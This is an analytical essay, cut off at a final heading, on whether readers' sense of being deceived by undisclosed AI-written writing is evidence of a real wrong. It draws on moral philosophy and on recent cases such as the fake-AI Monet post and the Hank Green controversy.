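If a reader learns about the AI and doesn't feel wronged, that is evidence too. In the example, 20 of the 80 readers who don't feel wronged actually were, so the probability of a wrong falls from 0.5 to one quarter. With these numbers, this reaction should change your mind more than a complaint does. Anyone who counts Gaskovski's shock as evidence should therefore also count the commenter who knew about the AI and still thought the Fyodor essay was probably the best thing they had read all year. Happy readers who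 never learned about the AI aren't evidence for either side.

Researchers could estimate how often readers feel wronged when a publisher has hidden nothing. They could publish AI-written posts with a plain label at the top, find readers who overlooked it, and ask how they felt on learning that AI had written the post. If most of those readers felt just as wronged as readers of unlabelled posts, the feeling would be poor evidence that a publisher had hidden anything.

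### A thousand angry readers

A thousand complaints don't necessarily settle the matter, though they would if the readers were independent witnesses. In the example, each reader who feels wronged doubles the odds that there was a real wrong, so ten independent readers would raise even odds to 1,024 to 1.

But the odds keep doubling only if, once you know whether there was a wrong, knowing how one reader feels doesn't help you predict how another feels. Suppose a popular columnist has taught all thousand readers to resent anything made with AI, so that either all of them feel wronged or none do. You can then predict the other 999 readers' feelings from the first, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at two thirds. In Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's example, David treats Carol and Bob as two sources, which is the same mistake if both got their stories about Alice from Eve.

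Even a small chance of a shared cause limits how much evidence a large number of readers can provide. Suppose that in one out of ten cases where the publisher did nothing wrong, something such as a wave of hostile news about AI makes every reader feel wronged. The probability that they would all feel wronged by an innocent publisher is then at least 10 percent, so their agreement can multiply the odds of a real wrong by at most ten. If the probability of a real wrong starts at 50 percent, it can't rise above 10/11, or about 91 percent, however many readers feel wronged.

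Readers' shared feeling of being deceived is poor evidence of wrongdoing if its cause would produce the feeling even when nobody had done anything wrong. But a shared cause can also lead people to the truth. If a thousand people smell smoke because a building is on fire, they all believe there is a fire for the same reason, and they are all correct.

It therefore helps more to hear from different kinds of reader than from more readers of the same kind. One more reader who already hates generative AI adds little evidence. Paul Graham's reaction is more informative, because he accepts AI when people use it in the right way and still feels lied to when founders send him AI-written emails. The experiment on health posts by Long and colleagues is better evidence still, because a shared dislike of AI can't easily explain why late disclosure reduced trust in the agency more than early labels did.

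### Evidence of a lie, a lost good or a broken norm

"A real wrong or loss" could mean that the publisher lied, readers missed out on something valuable, or the publisher broke a rule people expect publishers to follow. The same feeling can be strong evidence for one of these and weak evidence for another.

Readers' feelings are poor evidence that a publisher deceived them. Deception depends on what the publisher knew and intended, but readers get upset when they learn that AI wrote the work. They may feel much the same whether the publisher hid the AI deliberately, forgot to mention it, or disclosed it on a page they never opened. The byline, the About page, and the publisher's answers to questions about authorship are better evidence of which happened.

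Readers' feelings are better evidence that something valuable was missing, because readers often know what they were hoping to find. Suppose a widower reads an essay about grief because he wants the company of someone who has been through it. If he says he lost that company when he learned that an AI wrote the essay, it is hard to contradict him. He can lose this even if nobody is to blame. If the accusation against The Martello Journal's contributor is true, the journal's readers may have missed contact with a writer even though the editors acted honestly.

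The feeling doesn't show exactly what was missing, but the comparison with a secret ghostwriter can help. Readers who would mind a ghostwriter just as much probably wanted a connection with the named author, while those who wouldn't mind may have wanted only to know that a person wrote the words.

Readers' feeling of being deceived is strongest as evidence that someone has broken a norm. A social norm consists partly of shared expectations and a readiness to resent anyone who violates them, so widespread resentment helps to show that the norm exists. This holds even if many readers learned the rule from the same sources, since most people learn norms that way. But a norm can exist and still be bad. When people resented women for wearing trousers, their resentment was good evidence of a rule about clothing, but it didn't show that women had a duty to follow it. Readers who expect disclosure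 still need to explain what that expectation protects.

A blogger who can prove that she never meant to fool anyone has answered the charge of deception, but a widower who read her blog for company may still have lost that. Feeling that loss wouldn't show that she lied to him.

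## Arguments that the reaction is misplaced

When a widower complains that an essay about grief no longer comforts him because he has learned that AI generated it, the publisher can try to explain the complaint away with a debunking argument. Such an argument holds that a judgement deserves less trust because its causes have nothing to do with its truth. Suppose you feel sure that a colleague dislikes you, then learn that your new medication makes people feel disliked. The colleague may still dislike you, but your feeling is no longer a reason to think so.

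### What a debunking argument has to show

The best-known examples in ethics involve runaway trolleys. Most people would divert a trolley that is about to kill five people onto a side track where it will kill one. But most wouldn't push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although that would also kill one person and save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains while they judged such cases and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was up close, as in pushing.

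Peter Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argued that people evolved a strong emotional response to close-quarters violence because, for most of our history, they could attack each other only in that way. Killing someone by diverting a trolley has been possible only for the last century or two. Singer thought the age of a method of killing makes no moral difference, and concluded that the two ways of killing very probably don't differ in any morally relevant way.

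*Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compared gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and conscious reasoning to its manual mode. According to *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott, 2016), Greene later argued that we should rely less on gut reactions when a problem is unfamiliar. He reasoned that evolution, culture or personal experience has to train these reactions by trial and error, so it would be a "cognitive miracle" if untrained ones were reliable. Greene gives two signs that a problem is unfamiliar: it arises from recent cultural developments, or people disagree about what to do without seeming to disagree about the facts. Arguments about AI-generated essays show both signs.

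That is a good reason to be wary of gut reactions to AI itself, but a weaker reason to distrust readers who object to being misled about who wrote something. People have had centuries of experience with that kind of deception, such as discovering that a suitor's letters were written by a more eloquent friend.

Debunkers have most trouble showing that the cause of a judgement is irrelevant to its truth. In an example of Greene's that Lott repeats, juries in death penalty cases are sensitive to race, they ought not to be, and so they sometimes decide badly. Research supports the claim about what juries do, but the claim about what they ought to do is a moral one, which works here because almost everyone accepts it. Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that the trolley argument also depends on a moral intuition about which factors matter, and that the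 brain scans contribute nothing to the argument. Singer had conceded that Greene's data alone couldn't prove any moral view right or wrong.

Lott goes further, arguing that an account of how we came to be inclined towards a moral judgement doesn't weaken any good reasons for it. If there are no good reasons, we should probably give the judgement up, whatever science tells us about its origins.

To debunk readers' feeling of being deceived, a publisher therefore has to identify its cause, show that the cause has no bearing on whether readers were wronged or lost anything, and answer any other reasons they can give. Even a successful argument would show only that the feeling isn't evidence of a wrong or a loss. A blogger who passed off a chatbot's invented memories as her own would have misled people even if everyone who complained did so out of prejudice.

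### Repugnance and disgust

Lott expects people to be able to give reasons for a moral judgement. The bioethicist Leon Kass thought this was too much to expect. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning, he granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But he wrote that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. Hardly anyone can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of eating human flesh, and Kass didn't think this made the horror suspect.

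Someone who agreed with Kass could defend Ruth Gaskovski's reaction in the same way. She felt creeped out when she learned that AI had written the Fyodor essay, and perhaps she had noticed something wrong that nobody could yet explain.

Singer describes research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that gives a reason for doubt. Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people quickly said that this was wrong, and mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm. When they remembered that the story ruled these out, many said that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. People have felt just as certain in their repugnance at interracial marriage. Kass could call the first reaction wisdom, but his essay gives us no dependable way to tell wise repugnance from bigotry.

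In her 2004 book *Hiding from Humanity*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that disgust responds to an idea of contamination more than to real danger. She drew on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people refused a drink after someone dipped a sterilised cockroach in it. Societies have also directed disgust at groups who had harmed nobody, including Jews, women and gay men. Nussbaum thought anger was a better guide in principle. People can be angry for bad reasons, but anger is about a harm or a wrong, and others can examine whether one took place.

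Readers' reactions to AI include disgust, which "I was creeped out" may express, and accusations such as "you lied to me", which the publisher can answer. Some reactions resemble a fear of contamination. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) calls suspicion of AI use a "purity test", in which people treat using a chatbot to guide one's thinking as no different from generating a whole work. Nussbaum's criticism is strong against that attitude but much weaker against readers who feel deceived, because most of them, unlike Haidt's speechless participants, can explain that they thought a person had written the piece.

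### A real Monet with an AI label

A critic might say that these readers liked the work until they learned that AI had made it, so they are reacting to that news and not to the work. An episode in May 2026 gave this explanation some support.

An anonymous artist who posts on X as SHL0MS shared a detail from one of Claude Monet's *Water Lilies*, painted around 1915 and now in a Munich museum. He added the platform's "Made with AI" label, wrote that he had just generated the picture with AI in Monet's style, and asked people to describe in as much detail as possible what made it inferior to a real Monet.

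PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* (2026) collects many of the replies. One person wrote that the reflections were just noise, whereas Monet had understood how light behaves on water. Another found no coherent composition, and a third called the picture slop that achieved about 20 percent of Monet's style. Someone drew lines over it to show how badly it guided the eye. Many critics deleted their replies when they learned that the painting was a real Monet.

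The episode is less damning than it sounds. SHL0MS asked only for faults, so people who admired the picture had little reason to reply, and there was no comparison group of people who knew it was a Monet and looked for faults. Lichtenberg (2026), in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, seems to have counted everyone who viewed the post as a critic, since Semafor counts the replies in the hundreds. Some complaints, such as the lack of physical texture, would be true of any painting on a phone screen. Not everyone was swayed by the AI label. Lichtenberg quotes an oil painter, Kendric Tonn, who defended the picture's depth and called it "a very credible Monet", and an art historian, A.V. Marraccini, who recognised it by its brushwork as a detail from a late Monet.

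Both articles connect the episode with a 2024 study by Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto. Participants generally preferred AI-generated pictures to human-made ones, but gave lower ratings to pictures they believed were AI-generated, whether or not they were. The articles describe this as the effect of telling people that AI made the pictures. But the passage they quote is about what participants themselves believed, and some may have guessed that a picture was AI-generated because they disliked it.

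Even if the label causes the whole reaction, it tells people where a work came from, so reacting to it is a mistake only if origin doesn't matter. The two sides disagree about whether it does. Someone who learns that a restaurant's owner wrote its most glowing review should discount the review, even though the words haven't changed. Critics who compare readers to Greene's juries assume that a work's origin is as irrelevant as a defendant's race.

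An AI label shouldn't change people's opinion of things it gives no information about. Whether a painting has a focal point doesn't depend on who painted it, and the Monet critics went wrong by seeing faults of this kind. Readers make the same mistake if they decide that a sentence is clumsy because AI wrote it. But a reader who says "I thought this was somebody's real grief" is making a claim about the work's origin, and the label is directly relevant to that. One of the Monet critics said only that the picture didn't make them feel anything. This is harder to call a mistake, because what people feel about a painting can reasonably depend on who they think made it.

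The Monet critics were also deceived, since SHL0MS had lied to them about where the picture came from. It was reasonable to believe him, but much less reasonable to start seeing bad brushwork as a result.

### A rule of thumb about bad writing

People may instead dislike AI writing because much of what they have seen is bad. Someone who searches for advice and keeps finding generic or made-up AI articles will start to treat any sign of AI as a warning that the rest isn't worth reading. That is sensible while most AI text is poor. But because the objection is to quality, it should weaken as AI writing improves, and it isn't a reason to resent a good piece.

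Some defenders of AI writing argue that readers should judge the work alone. Readers can enjoy a good piece and stop reading a bad one, whoever or whatever wrote it. On this view, readers who hunt for signs of AI end up suspecting human writers too, and miss what they could have learned. Many of the supposed signs are old habits of human prose that models picked up because they work. The defenders also blame much of the flatness of AI prose on people who ask a chatbot once and accept the result. Someone with good taste who generates a dozen versions of each sentence and keeps the best might do far better.

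Judging the work alone is good advice for someone who is reading to learn an idea. The usefulness of an explanation of why the sky is blue depends on its content, and a physics student needn't care who phrased it. But people also read to judge an author. An employer wants to know from a cover letter whether the applicant thinks clearly, and someone about to reply to a blog post wants to know whether its author has thoughts worth engaging with. If a model did the thinking, they can't learn that from the text.

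Many blog readers want both ideas and evidence about someone's experience. A post about leaving a religious community might contain an interesting idea about belonging and evidence about what one person went through. The idea is still interesting after the reader learns that AI wrote the post, but the evidence may no longer hold. Defenders of AI-generated posts can fairly say that the reader still has the idea, though they can't say that the reader was wrong to want the evidence too.

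The rule-of-thumb explanation also doesn't fit the timing of the reaction well. A shortcut for guessing quality is useful before you read, but Ted Gioia's readers already had his word, and often their own experience, that the Fyodor essay was good. Someone who closes a page at the first hint of AI may well be following a rule of thumb. It is less clear why someone who has finished and admired an essay would still need one, though the explanation may be right about some of these readers, since habits can outlast their usefulness.

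Berker raises a further difficulty for such arguments. We normally call a way of thinking a heuristic when we know the right answers and can see where it misses them. Readers can often check whether a piece is any good by reading it, but whether its publisher wronged them is the question in dispute. Anyone who calls their resentment a crude shortcut has already assumed an answer to that question.

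We can test whether readers object to AI writing only because it is poor. If good AI writing becomes common and readers still resent finding out afterwards that AI wrote it, then quality was not their only complaint.

### Jobs, status and loyalty

People in the entertainment industry could lose their jobs to AI, so they have an obvious interest in making AI work disreputable. Axios describes hostility to AI in every part of the industry. Kane Parsons, who directed the 2026 film *Backrooms*, said he would probably make generative AI disappear forever if he could, and an entire episode of the television comedy *Hacks* attacked it.

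Status may also matter. Spotting AI makes a person look discerning, which may help explain why someone wrote more than 700 words about the faults of the supposedly fake Monet. Condemning an accused writer also shows your friends which side you are on. People can have these motives whether or not a publisher misled anyone, so anger that comes entirely from them is not evidence that a publisher did.

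Prejudice against particular people would be worse. A writer at the entertainment site Pajiba says that the few people who have faced repercussions over alleged AI use have not been white. A few cases can't establish that race was the reason. But if accusers are harsher on some races than others, they are making the same mistake as Greene's juries, and in this case nobody would dispute that race is irrelevant.

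Even so, people with bad motives can be right. A baker who reports a rival for selling yesterday's bread as fresh may care only about his own sales, but the accusation may still be true, and inspecting the bread would show whether it is.

Worry about jobs also can't explain why people mind more when the use of AI is hidden, as they did in the experiment by Long and colleagues. A novelist who fears losing work to machines has as much to fear from a labelled AI novel as from an unlabelled one. Worry about jobs is a much better explanation of why some people object to all generative AI, labelled or not.

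### Editors, speechwriters and ghostwriters

Critics can also accuse readers of inconsistency. The same people who feel deceived by an AI-written post read newspaper articles that editors have reworked, applaud speeches that politicians didn't write and buy celebrities' ghostwritten memoirs. If hidden human help doesn't bother them, the critics argue, then they must be objecting to the machine, and they call it deception because that sounds more respectable.

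Readers can consistently accept human ghostwriting and resent AI-generated posts, partly because they usually know about the human help. For the same reason, someone can accept a president's use of a speechwriter but resent a friend who secretly hired one for a wedding toast.

Some readers who say they object only to dishonesty are inconsistent. Imagine a subscriber who wouldn't mind learning that a blogger's sister had secretly written all her personal essays, but would be furious to learn that a chatbot had. He would have been misled about the author in both cases, so that can't be what upsets him. He might reply that with the sister he was at least reading a human being, which is a coherent thing to care about. But then his complaint is about losing contact with a person, and he is wrong to say it is only about honesty.

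Pointing out an inconsistency also doesn't show which way to resolve it. If a teacher punishes one pupil for copying but not another, it doesn't follow that copying is fine. Someone who accepts secret ghostwriters but rejects secret AI could become more accepting of AI or less accepting of ghostwriters.

### When the accusation is wrong or doubtful

All of these explanations look more convincing when people get upset about AI that may not have been used. This seems to have happened in summer 2026 to Hank Green, who has made popular educational videos on YouTube for nearly twenty years.

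In a video posted on 29 July, Green said "I appreciate the pushback" without any apparent context. Chatbots often use the phrase when a user challenges them, and many viewers concluded that Green had read out an AI-written script with the chatbot's reply still in it. They had some reason to be suspicious. According to Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026), a video of his from the week before had included an AI-generated graphic with incorrect maths. Green had apologised, saying he had found the graphic online in a rush.

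Green says he ad-libbed the line in response to a guest. *‘I’m mortified’: YouTube star Hank Green apologizes for ChatGPT overuse* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he did admit to using ChatGPT for research. *Hank Green’s problem is not with AI* (Lindsay, 2026) quotes a post he later deleted, in which he said he had been "relying too much on generated notes". On Reddit he explained that AI had quickly found him papers he didn't know existed, but had kept him from finding his own way into a topic. "You need to know that my words are mine," he told his audience. He believed they had been, but he had been working so fast that his own process wasn't clear to him.

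He paused his personal channel, then announced that no language model will write, edit or outline any part of a script. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) says he admitted to relying on AI for script writing, but his own account does not go that far.

Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos* accepts that the line was his, while Plagiarism Today considers its origin unclear. The phrase alone can't show whether he or an AI wrote it. Scientific American also quotes Daphne Ippolito, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who has noticed that people who rely heavily on AI for their writing begin to talk like it. If this happened to Green, his viewers were wrong about the script but noticed a real sign of how much he was using AI.

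Many viewers stayed upset after Green denied using AI to write, so they evidently objected to his using it for research too. The charge of inconsistency is strongest here. Joe Hanson, who hosts the PBS science series *Be Smart*, told Scientific American that he has also used AI to work through complex topics, and Lichtenberg's article about the Monet ends with a note that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool. But Plagiarism Today points out that Green and his brother had built their reputation on being open and very human, and that he had often criticised AI in public. Some fans even asked whether AI had written an old, clumsy video about knitting, which Green denied. His viewers may have been too hard on him, but they were judging him by what they had come to expect from him, not by what they expected from Fortune.

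The evidence about *Shy Girl*, Mia Ballard's horror novel, which Hachette withdrew, is harder to assess. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that the disputed estimate of 78 percent AI-generated text came from a test by Max Spero, the founder of the detection company Pangram. The New York Times analyzed the book with several detection tools and found recurring patterns such as gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. According to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, Hachette also concluded from its own investigation that AI had generated large portions of the book.

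Ballard, who blames an editor for the passages in question, told the Times that her name was ruined for something she "didn't even personally do". Publishers Weekly (2026) quotes a commentator who accused Hachette of sacrificing her without giving her a chance to defend herself in public.

Several detectors provide better evidence than one, but they can share the same weaknesses, and many human horror writers also use melodramatic adjectives. No detector can show who put a passage into a manuscript. Ballard's account could be true even if the book contains AI text, and if it is true, she was among the people misled. Readers could then be justified in their disappointment with the novel but not in their anger at her.

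An accusation of AI use can do damage before anyone settles whether it is true. Axios reports that a $2 million book deal for Jerry Falade collapsed amid rumours of AI use, which Falade denies. Outrage may not have been the main reason, since the trade publication Deadline reported a fear that any AI use would make the book impossible to copyright.

Readers can easily be wrong when they suspect that a post is AI-generated. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 posts are secretly AI-generated, and that readers suspect 60 of these and 90 of the 900 that people wrote. They are six times as likely to suspect an AI post as a human one, but 90 of their 150 suspicions are false. That is a strong reason not to accuse anyone because of a single phrase.

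But it gives us no reason to think that readers of the other 60 posts are wrong to mind. A man who mistakenly suspects his wife of an affair shows poor judgment about when to be suspicious, but nobody would infer that affairs are harmless. The same is true of resentment based on a false belief about AI. Neither Green nor Ballard replied that it wouldn't matter if AI had written their words. They may only have been thinking of their audiences, but their denials make sense because both sides treat the question as important.

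False alarms do count heavily against the claim that people can sense when a work has no human author. Readers sometimes say they can feel that AI writing has no soul, and one of the Monet critics said that the picture "lacks the mess of humanity". Monet had painted it by hand in his seventies, so the critic wasn't sensing the absence of a human. False alarms don't undermine a reader's complaint that a blogger falsely claimed to have written a post herself, because that complaint doesn't depend on sensing anything in the prose.

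## Whether distress and preferences count on their own

Even if the publisher's explanations are right, and feeling deceived by an AI-written post is no evidence of a wrong or a loss, the feeling is still unpleasant. A considerate host will take a house spider outside if it terrifies a guest, even though the guest's terror is no evidence that the spider is dangerous. Readers' distress might give publishers a similar reason to label AI-written posts. Readers' preferences might matter too, whether or not anyone gets upset, since many people would rather read something a person wrote.

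### Distress at what other people do

In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that distress at merely knowing what others do should carry no weight. A British government committee had recommended that the law stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting adults in private, and some people were distressed to know that such acts went on. Hart thought nobody who values individual liberty can accept a right to be protected from this distress. If it counted as a harm, so would distress at anything else people would rather others didn't do, and everyone would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to.

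The distress can be severe. Ten (1980), in a study of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, quotes Robert Paul Wolff's remark that having a meat-eater in the community may hurt a principled vegetarian as much as a blow to the face. On Hart's view, its severity makes no difference, because otherwise a sufficiently sensitive vegetarian could stop everyone else from eating meat. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that Mill must have considered such distress a good thing, because Mill thought moral confrontation shatters complacency and leads to progress.

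Hart's objection is a good answer to someone who never reads AI-written essays but hates knowing that strangers publish and enjoy them. It doesn't answer a reader who mistook an unlabelled AI post for a person's, because she is upset about something the publisher did to her. The publisher also can't claim to be confronting her in the way Mill valued. An AI essay might shake her belief that machines can't write well, but only if she knows that AI wrote it.

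Hart was also writing about punishment. In an excerpt reprinted in *Selected Topics in Philosophy* (Burra, 2018), he says that legal coercion always needs justifying, partly because the threat of punishment makes even people who never break the law suppress their desires. A one-line label burdens a publisher far less than a criminal penalty would, so a much weaker reason could justify asking for the label.

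### Feinberg's tests for offence

Joel Feinberg (1985) argued in *Offense to others* that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal prohibition, though other reasons can outweigh it. He asked readers to imagine a bus ride on which the other passengers do one revolting thing after another. He based his tests for when such feelings justify a prohibition on nuisance law, which weighs a neighbour's discomfort against the usefulness of, say, a noisy workshop.

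Feinberg judged how serious an offence is by how intense the feeling is, how long it lasts, how many people would share it, how easily they could have avoided it, and whether they chose to expose themselves to it. He weighed this against the value of the conduct to the people doing it and to everyone else, and asked whether the people responsible could have done it less offensively.

Readers' distress at an undisclosed AI blog post is usually mild. Ruth Gaskovski felt violated, but many people are probably only briefly annoyed. It is harder to judge how widespread the distress is. Most news readers in one survey wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, but people can want to know something without being upset when nobody tells them. Feinberg gave less weight to reactions that only unusually sensitive people have, so by his standard, the distress of a reader who is sickened to learn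 that AI wrote a guide to kettles would count for little.

How much readers' offence counts depends most on whether they could avoid the post. If it has a label at the top, anyone who dislikes AI writing can close it within seconds, so any offence it causes hardly counts. Without a label, readers who don't recognise AI writing can't avoid it. Their choice to visit the blog, which the publisher may cite in reply, was a choice to read what they thought was a person's work. Feinberg's passenger similarly chose to take a bus without choosing the spectacle on it.

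An AI-generated post may be useful, and AI may help a writer with dyslexia publish it. But the publisher could have offered the same post with a label, so these benefits don't justify leaving the label off. Leaving it off mainly protects the publisher's traffic and reputation. It can also protect a writer's privacy if disclosing the use of AI would reveal a disability, but a label can mention AI without explaining why the writer used it.

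By Feinberg's tests, an undisclosed AI post is usually a minor offence that the publisher could easily have prevented. This gives publishers a weak reason to label such posts. In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, Simpson (2018) accepts for the sake of argument that being offended can restrict people's liberty as a nuisance does, but he argues that regulating offence can lead people to take offence more often. If publishers treated AI text as a hazard that readers need protection from, more readers might come to find it upsetting. A plain note about how a post was written seems less likely to have this effect.

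In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) says that the criminal law should prevent harms and offences only if they are also wrongs, meaning that people suffer them unwillingly and that nothing justifies or excuses them. By this standard, a reader's distress counts against the publisher only if the publisher wronged her.

### Being upset about being wronged

A reader who feels deceived is upset because she thinks the publisher wronged her, whereas a guest can be terrified of a spider without thinking the host did anything wrong. The reader can't show that the publisher's act was wrong just by saying it upset her, because she wouldn't have been upset if she hadn't already thought it was wrong. If being upset were enough, people could make any act wrong just by feeling strongly that it was.

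The philosopher Richard Wollheim used this circularity to argue that even utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness and suffering they cause, should ignore such distress. As Ten explains, Wollheim thought utilitarians should add up an act's effects as if nobody had yet formed any moral attitudes to it. Ten objects that pain caused by a false belief is still pain. If a man lives in terror because he wrongly believes that somebody is going to kill him, a utilitarian has to count his terror.

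Ten also points out that many people aren't utilitarians. They may think an act is wrong for reasons unrelated to its consequences, so they aren't reasoning in a circle when it distresses them. For example, a reader may think that passing off a machine's words as your own is dishonest, whether or not anyone minds. The act also distresses her, but her objection doesn't depend on that distress.

Wollheim is right that a reader's distress can't make the publisher guilty of deceiving her, because any deception happened before she was upset. But Ten is right that the distress is real. If a publisher knows that saying nothing about AI use will upset people and could easily prevent it, failing to do so is inconsiderate, even if they are upset because of a mistake. That is a much smaller fault than lying to them.

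### When better concealment beats honesty

Counting only distress has an odd result, because readers of an unlabelled post get upset only if they find out that AI wrote it. Suppose a blogger with 1,000 readers publishes a personal essay written by AI, and we score each reader's distress, with 1 point for a moment's irritation and 20 for a ruined day.

If she labels the essay, 300 readers are mildly disappointed that she didn't write it herself. If she leaves the label off, 100 readers find out and mind much more. If she also hides the AI's role by removing phrases typical of the model and inventing a story about her many drafts, only 20 readers find out, but they are furious about the cover-up.

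| What the blogger does | Readers upset | Points each | Total distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the essay | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Leaves the label off | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hides the AI's role carefully | 20 | 20 | 400 |

If only distress matters, she should hide the AI's role carefully, even though each reader who finds out minds ten times as much as a reader disappointed by the label. Hiding it perfectly would be better still. Similarly, in discussing people who are distressed by others' private sex lives, Ten notes that it may be relatively easy to shield a sensitive person from knowing what goes on.

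Someone who wants to count only distress could reply that the example ignores other people. Suppose each discovery also causes 15 points of distress among people who hear about it and start to doubt other bloggers. Careful hiding then causes 20 × 35 = 700 points of distress, so the label is better. But if the blogger hid her use of AI well enough that only ten readers found out, the total would be 350, and hiding would be better again. Counting only distress therefore implies that her only mistake was hiding it badly, which can't be right.

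Theories that count unfulfilled preferences do better. Ten describes preference utilitarianism as the view that satisfying any desire is good in itself. A desire can go unsatisfied without your knowing it, as when a vegetarian enjoys a soup made with chicken stock. Suppose that 600 of the blogger's readers want any personal essay they read to be the work of the person named on it. A label would let them skip this one, but without it all 600 read something they wanted to avoid, however well she hides the AI's role. If each of these unfulfilled preferences counts for two points, careful hiding scores 400 + 1,200 = 1,600 points and perfect hiding scores 1,200, compared with 600 for the label.

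That result could still reverse if enough readers enjoyed the essay more without a label. Theories based on rights avoid this because they don't add everyone's gains and losses together. If the blogger violates her readers' rights by deceiving them, she does so when they read the essay, and those who find out later only learn that it happened. Feinberg thought people could have a grievance when someone takes advantage of them without harming their interests. On that view, the 980 readers who never find out have a grievance they don't know about, like Nagel's man whose friends ridicule him behind his back.

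But someone who relies on rights has to show that readers had a right. This is easy to show if the blogger invented a story about her drafts, but much harder if she published an unsigned guide to kettles.

### Caring how things are made

A preference for human writing may be a process preference, which is a preference about how something was made that holds even if the finished thing is no different. Someone who buys a handmade mug may want a potter to have shaped it. If she learns that a factory moulded it and added realistic thumbprints, she may feel cheated even though it holds coffee just as well.

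The law review article *Preferences for Processes* (Kysar, 2004) argues that people can have several good reasons to care how goods are made. It responds to critics of such preferences, who think consumers should care about what a product does and leave questions about production to others.

First, consumers may want to change how companies make things. A 1990 US law required a warning on products made with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though the products themselves were no different from others. The government hoped shoppers would avoid these products, giving manufacturers a reason to stop using the chemicals. A reader who avoids AI-written blogs to help human writers keep their jobs has a similar aim, and critics can fairly ask whether avoiding them helps.

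People may also want a say, whatever effect it has. The US Food and Drug Administration ran focus groups in which people learned how many foods contained genetically modified ingredients. They were more outraged that the food supply could have changed without their knowledge than worried about their health. They wanted labels partly to "send a message" to biotechnology companies. Many readers who discover how much of the web is now AI-generated might react similarly.

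Other preferences are part of how people try to live. Kosher rules cover who may handle food and how they prepare it, including practices that don't affect its taste or nutritional value. Kysar points out that people who keep kosher are usually following a personal moral practice, not trying to reform the food industry or make a public statement. Similarly, someone might want to read only what other people have thought and written. Like people who keep kosher, she doesn't have to prove that what she chooses is better.

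Kysar also cites a study by the economist Richard Thaler, in which people on a beach would pay more for the same beer from a fancy hotel than from a run-down grocery. This is weaker support, because they may just have thought it fair for a hotel to charge more.

Readers can't act on a preference about AI authorship if they don't know that a post is AI-generated. Traffic to an unlabelled post therefore shows only that readers liked the post they thought they were getting, and a publisher can't use it to argue that they don't care very much. Kysar makes this point about consumer policy in general. People's choices depend partly on what sellers tell them, so those choices can't settle what sellers should tell them.

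### Preferences about other people

Not every preference deserves the same respect. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person does or gets, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that treating people as equals means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones, because counting both would count some people twice.

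Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty residents want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 wouldn't use either, but they admire swimmers and vote for the pool, which wins 60 to 50. Dworkin would say that the swimmers' wishes have received extra weight because their neighbours think well of them. Hart replied that nobody was counted twice, because each resident had one vote. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but the theatregoers still lose because of what other people think of swimmers, which is Dworkin's underlying worry.

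Mill had made a related point when he wrote that a person's attachment to his own opinion isn't on a par with someone else's offence at his holding it. He compared this to the difference between an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

By Dworkin's test, "I want the essays I read to be written by people" is a personal preference, because it is about what the reader gets, while "I want nobody to publish AI essays" is an external one. The same person may have both, as the editors of The Martello Journal seem to. A publisher who labels AI essays respects the personal preference. People who still object to other readers enjoying those essays are in much the same position as the people whose distress Hart refused to count.

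But the test isn't enough, because prejudice can also take the form of a personal preference. A diner who refuses to eat food cooked by a Black chef is expressing a preference about his own dinner. Dworkin recognized this problem. He described a white law student who prefers white classmates, and argued that such a preference usually depends on contempt for Black people. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) likewise puts "personal preferences based on external preferences" in a separate category.

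Process preferences, which concern how goods are made, have sometimes served racial discrimination. Kysar notes that some campaigns for union-made goods served to exclude workers who weren't white, and that white supremacists in the 1960s boycotted shops whose owners they considered traitors to their race. He argues that such preferences are objectionable because they are about race, not about how goods are made. He would protect producers from discrimination based on who they are, but let consumers respond to a decision that a producer has made and can reverse.

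A preference for human authorship is on the acceptable side of that line. Publishers choose whether to use AI and can change that choice. The preference also needn't involve contempt for anyone. For example, a widower can want to read about grief from someone who has felt it without looking down on people who use chatbots.

Some people's preference for human writing may still conceal prejudice. One test is whether a reader would object just as much if a famous native speaker had generated the post. If he objects only when he suspects that a foreigner wrote it, his preference deserves no more respect than the diner's. Even an unprejudiced reader can make life harder for people who need AI to write fluently in a second language, so he has reason to distinguish help with grammar from wholesale generation, though he doesn't have to want to read both.

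His preference therefore counts even if it proves nothing about the value of human writing. It gives him a claim to the information he needs to act on it, but no claim that others stop publishing or reading AI work. His claim to that information is stronger when more readers share the preference, when it matters more to them, and when a publisher can easily serve it. If a reader likes only posts written on a Tuesday, for example, a blogger can't be expected to guess that, and she needn't print the day on every post. But if he asks her which day she wrote one, she shouldn't lie to him.

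## What publishers owe their audience

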